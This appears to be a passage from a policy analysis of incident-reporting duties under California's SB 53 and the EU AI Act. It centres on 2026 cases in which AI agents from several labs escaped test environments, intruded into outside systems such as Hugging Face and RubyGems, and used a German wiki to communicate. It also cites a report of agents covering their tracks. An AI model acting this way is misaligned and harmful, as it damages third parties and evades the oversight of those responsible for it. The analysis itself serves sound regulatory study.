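Two other cases from May suggest that OpenAI read its reporting duty narrowly for incidents that looked less serious. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website that spring. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the agents used the site as an improvised discussion forum. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover it.

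Press accounts conflict on whether the AI Office received a report. The Next Web wrote on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving one, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both could be right if OpenAI filed only after the story broke and Euractiv meant that it had not reported before then, but this is a guess. This uncertainty is a drawback of confidential reporting, since outsiders cannot check even whether a report exists.

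The Next Web also explains why the law may not have required a report. Nobody stole anything from the wiki or has demonstrated measurable harm, so an incident of this kind "has no obvious reporting clock". But the absence of theft or demonstrated harm is a poor basis for judging risk. Agents that were meant to work separately had found a place outside the company to communicate, and agents did much the same inside OpenAI before they attacked Hugging Face.

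RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, is a harder case because the facts are in dispute. Independent security researchers wrote in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report.

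Euractiv's headline presents this as a failure to report as EU rules require. The article is more cautious and notes that the act does not make clear how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported. OpenAI had nothing to report if it is right about the facts. If the researchers are right, OpenAI either lacked the records to see what its agents had done or saw it and judged it minor. A register of incidents judged not to be serious, like the one the GDPR requires for breaches, would let the AI Office tell which of these possibilities was true.

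Outsiders were the first to publicise all three of OpenAI's intrusions. Hugging Face announced one, a news agency another and independent researchers the third. This fits the record on data breaches, where companies learn of about half of all intrusions from someone else. It also implies that the known cases are the ones that left traces on other people's computers.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July, about ten days after OpenAI's announcement, that its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three other companies during cybersecurity tests. It had told the Commission before making the case public. Meta had also disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems by late August.

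In both cases, reporting failed mainly because of how the law defined an incident. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover either company's incidents, so the public learned of them because the companies chose to publish. The timing of Anthropic's announcement suggests that OpenAI's disclosure may have made it easier for Anthropic to publish or harder for it to stay quiet, and a deadline would not create that kind of pressure.

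Voluntary reporting can produce a lot of information when companies trust the recipient. In May 2026, before any of these intrusions became public, METR published a report on the risks of AI agents inside labs, using non-public material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. The companies had therefore detected dozens of such incidents and were willing to describe them to a nonprofit. Most of the incidents would probably fall below every legal threshold for reporting.

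### The AI Office's requests for information

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

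In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats them as the first test of whether the act applies to models that escape during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient.

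The Commission contacted both companies again in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The first of these questions shows that the Commission still had to ask the two companies for a count of their incidents four months after OpenAI's notification and more than a year after the duty to report serious incidents took effect. It could not get one from reports under Article 55, because each company decides which of its incidents are serious.

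A request for information avoids that problem because it does not depend on when the company became aware of an event or how the company classified it. The act also lets the Commission fine a provider for an incorrect or incomplete answer. But the office has to know enough to ask, and in this case it learned that partly from the press. The answers also arrive months after the event, so they can improve the rules but come too late to help the next victim that week.

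### Where each report went wrong

| Case | Who made it public first | What regulators received | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: escape inside its own network, May to July | OpenAI | No known report at the time | Classification: staff saw the signs but did not escalate them. The state definitions also leave out an escape that injures nobody |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | AI Office notified; California required nothing | Detection, since OpenAI took a week to notice; definition in California |
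| OpenAI: German wiki, May | Reuters | Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office | Definition, because no harm was shown; also timing, if OpenAI knew before September |
| OpenAI: RubyGems, May | Independent researchers | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | Classification, or detection if OpenAI lacked the records |
| Anthropic: three companies | Anthropic | Commission told before publication; California required nothing | Definition |
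| Meta: outside systems | Meta | California required nothing | Definition |

Definition appears in five of the six rows. Lateness appears in only one, and only as a possibility, although it dominates the statistics in breach law. This may be partly because outsiders can't see when reports are late, since nobody has published when OpenAI learned of the wiki or RubyGems incidents. But no deadline, however short, would have led to a report to California in any of these cases.

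### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, but since the Hugging Face incident they have publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened. OpenAI has less to lose from this than it might seem, because it has already published its worst known case and a wider reporting duty would bind competitors that have published nothing. Its request is still useful because it undercuts the argument that developers could not operate under a broader rule.

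State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The governor's November recommendations on wider reporting and emergency shutdowns would become law only if the legislature passed them.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is sensible in general. If criminals trick an AI lab employee into giving up a password, breach law already covers it, and an AI safety office would learn nothing from a report. But the statement does not address the Hugging Face incident that prompted it, in which the AI company's own model was the intruder. A definition can distinguish the two kinds of incident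 in one line.

Suppose California required a developer to report whenever its model gained access to someone else's system without permission and without the developer's instruction. That rule would cover Hugging Face, the three companies in Anthropic's case, Meta's cases and probably the wiki. Whether it covered RubyGems would depend on whose account is right. A lab would not have to estimate catastrophic risk, and it could usually apply the test within 72 hours of finding the evidence, just as a clinic can quickly tell that someone has been in its patient database.

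But it would not have produced a report before 11 July. To cover the compromise of 5 July, or what the team saw in May, the law would have to apply whenever a model gets out of the environment its developer meant to confine it to, even if it reaches nobody else. The objection is that labs test models to find such failures, and a duty to report each one could lead them to test less or to build environments with looser limits, so that less of what a model does counts as an escape. This objection has some merit. Requiring only a short notice, with no penalty, would reduce the problem but probably not remove it.

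The number of reports looks manageable. Even if all 44 incidents in METR's report had been reportable, they would still be fewer than the breach reports the UK regulator receives in a week. The true number of escapes is surely higher, and the count will rise as labs run more agents and monitor them better. But one report can cover many agents, as it would for the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700.

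In Europe the debate is mostly about the testing exemption. Lawmakers and legal experts told MLex that the incidents raise the question of whether the act should cover models still in testing. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, calls instead for full enforcement of the existing rules, up to fines and removal from the market, and for the capacity to verify what developers say about their models. Verification would help however the legal dispute ends, because an AI Office that relies on a developer's own account of an escape is in much the same position as the outside investigators were on the question of awareness.

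OpenAI has since changed its internal rules. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule in effect sets a deadline for classifying the alert and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If it had applied on 27 June and the alert had counted as severe enough, the on-call staff could not have let the run continue merely because they saw no need to stop it. In September the company announced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster and disclosed further cases under it.

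In late May, six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI saw agents doing two things they were not allowed to do. A wider definition of a reportable incident would have covered this event. But if the reporting period begins only when the leaders responsible for incidents understand what has happened, it would not have begun until someone told them. None of the state proposals will do much about warnings like this one unless they also specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period.
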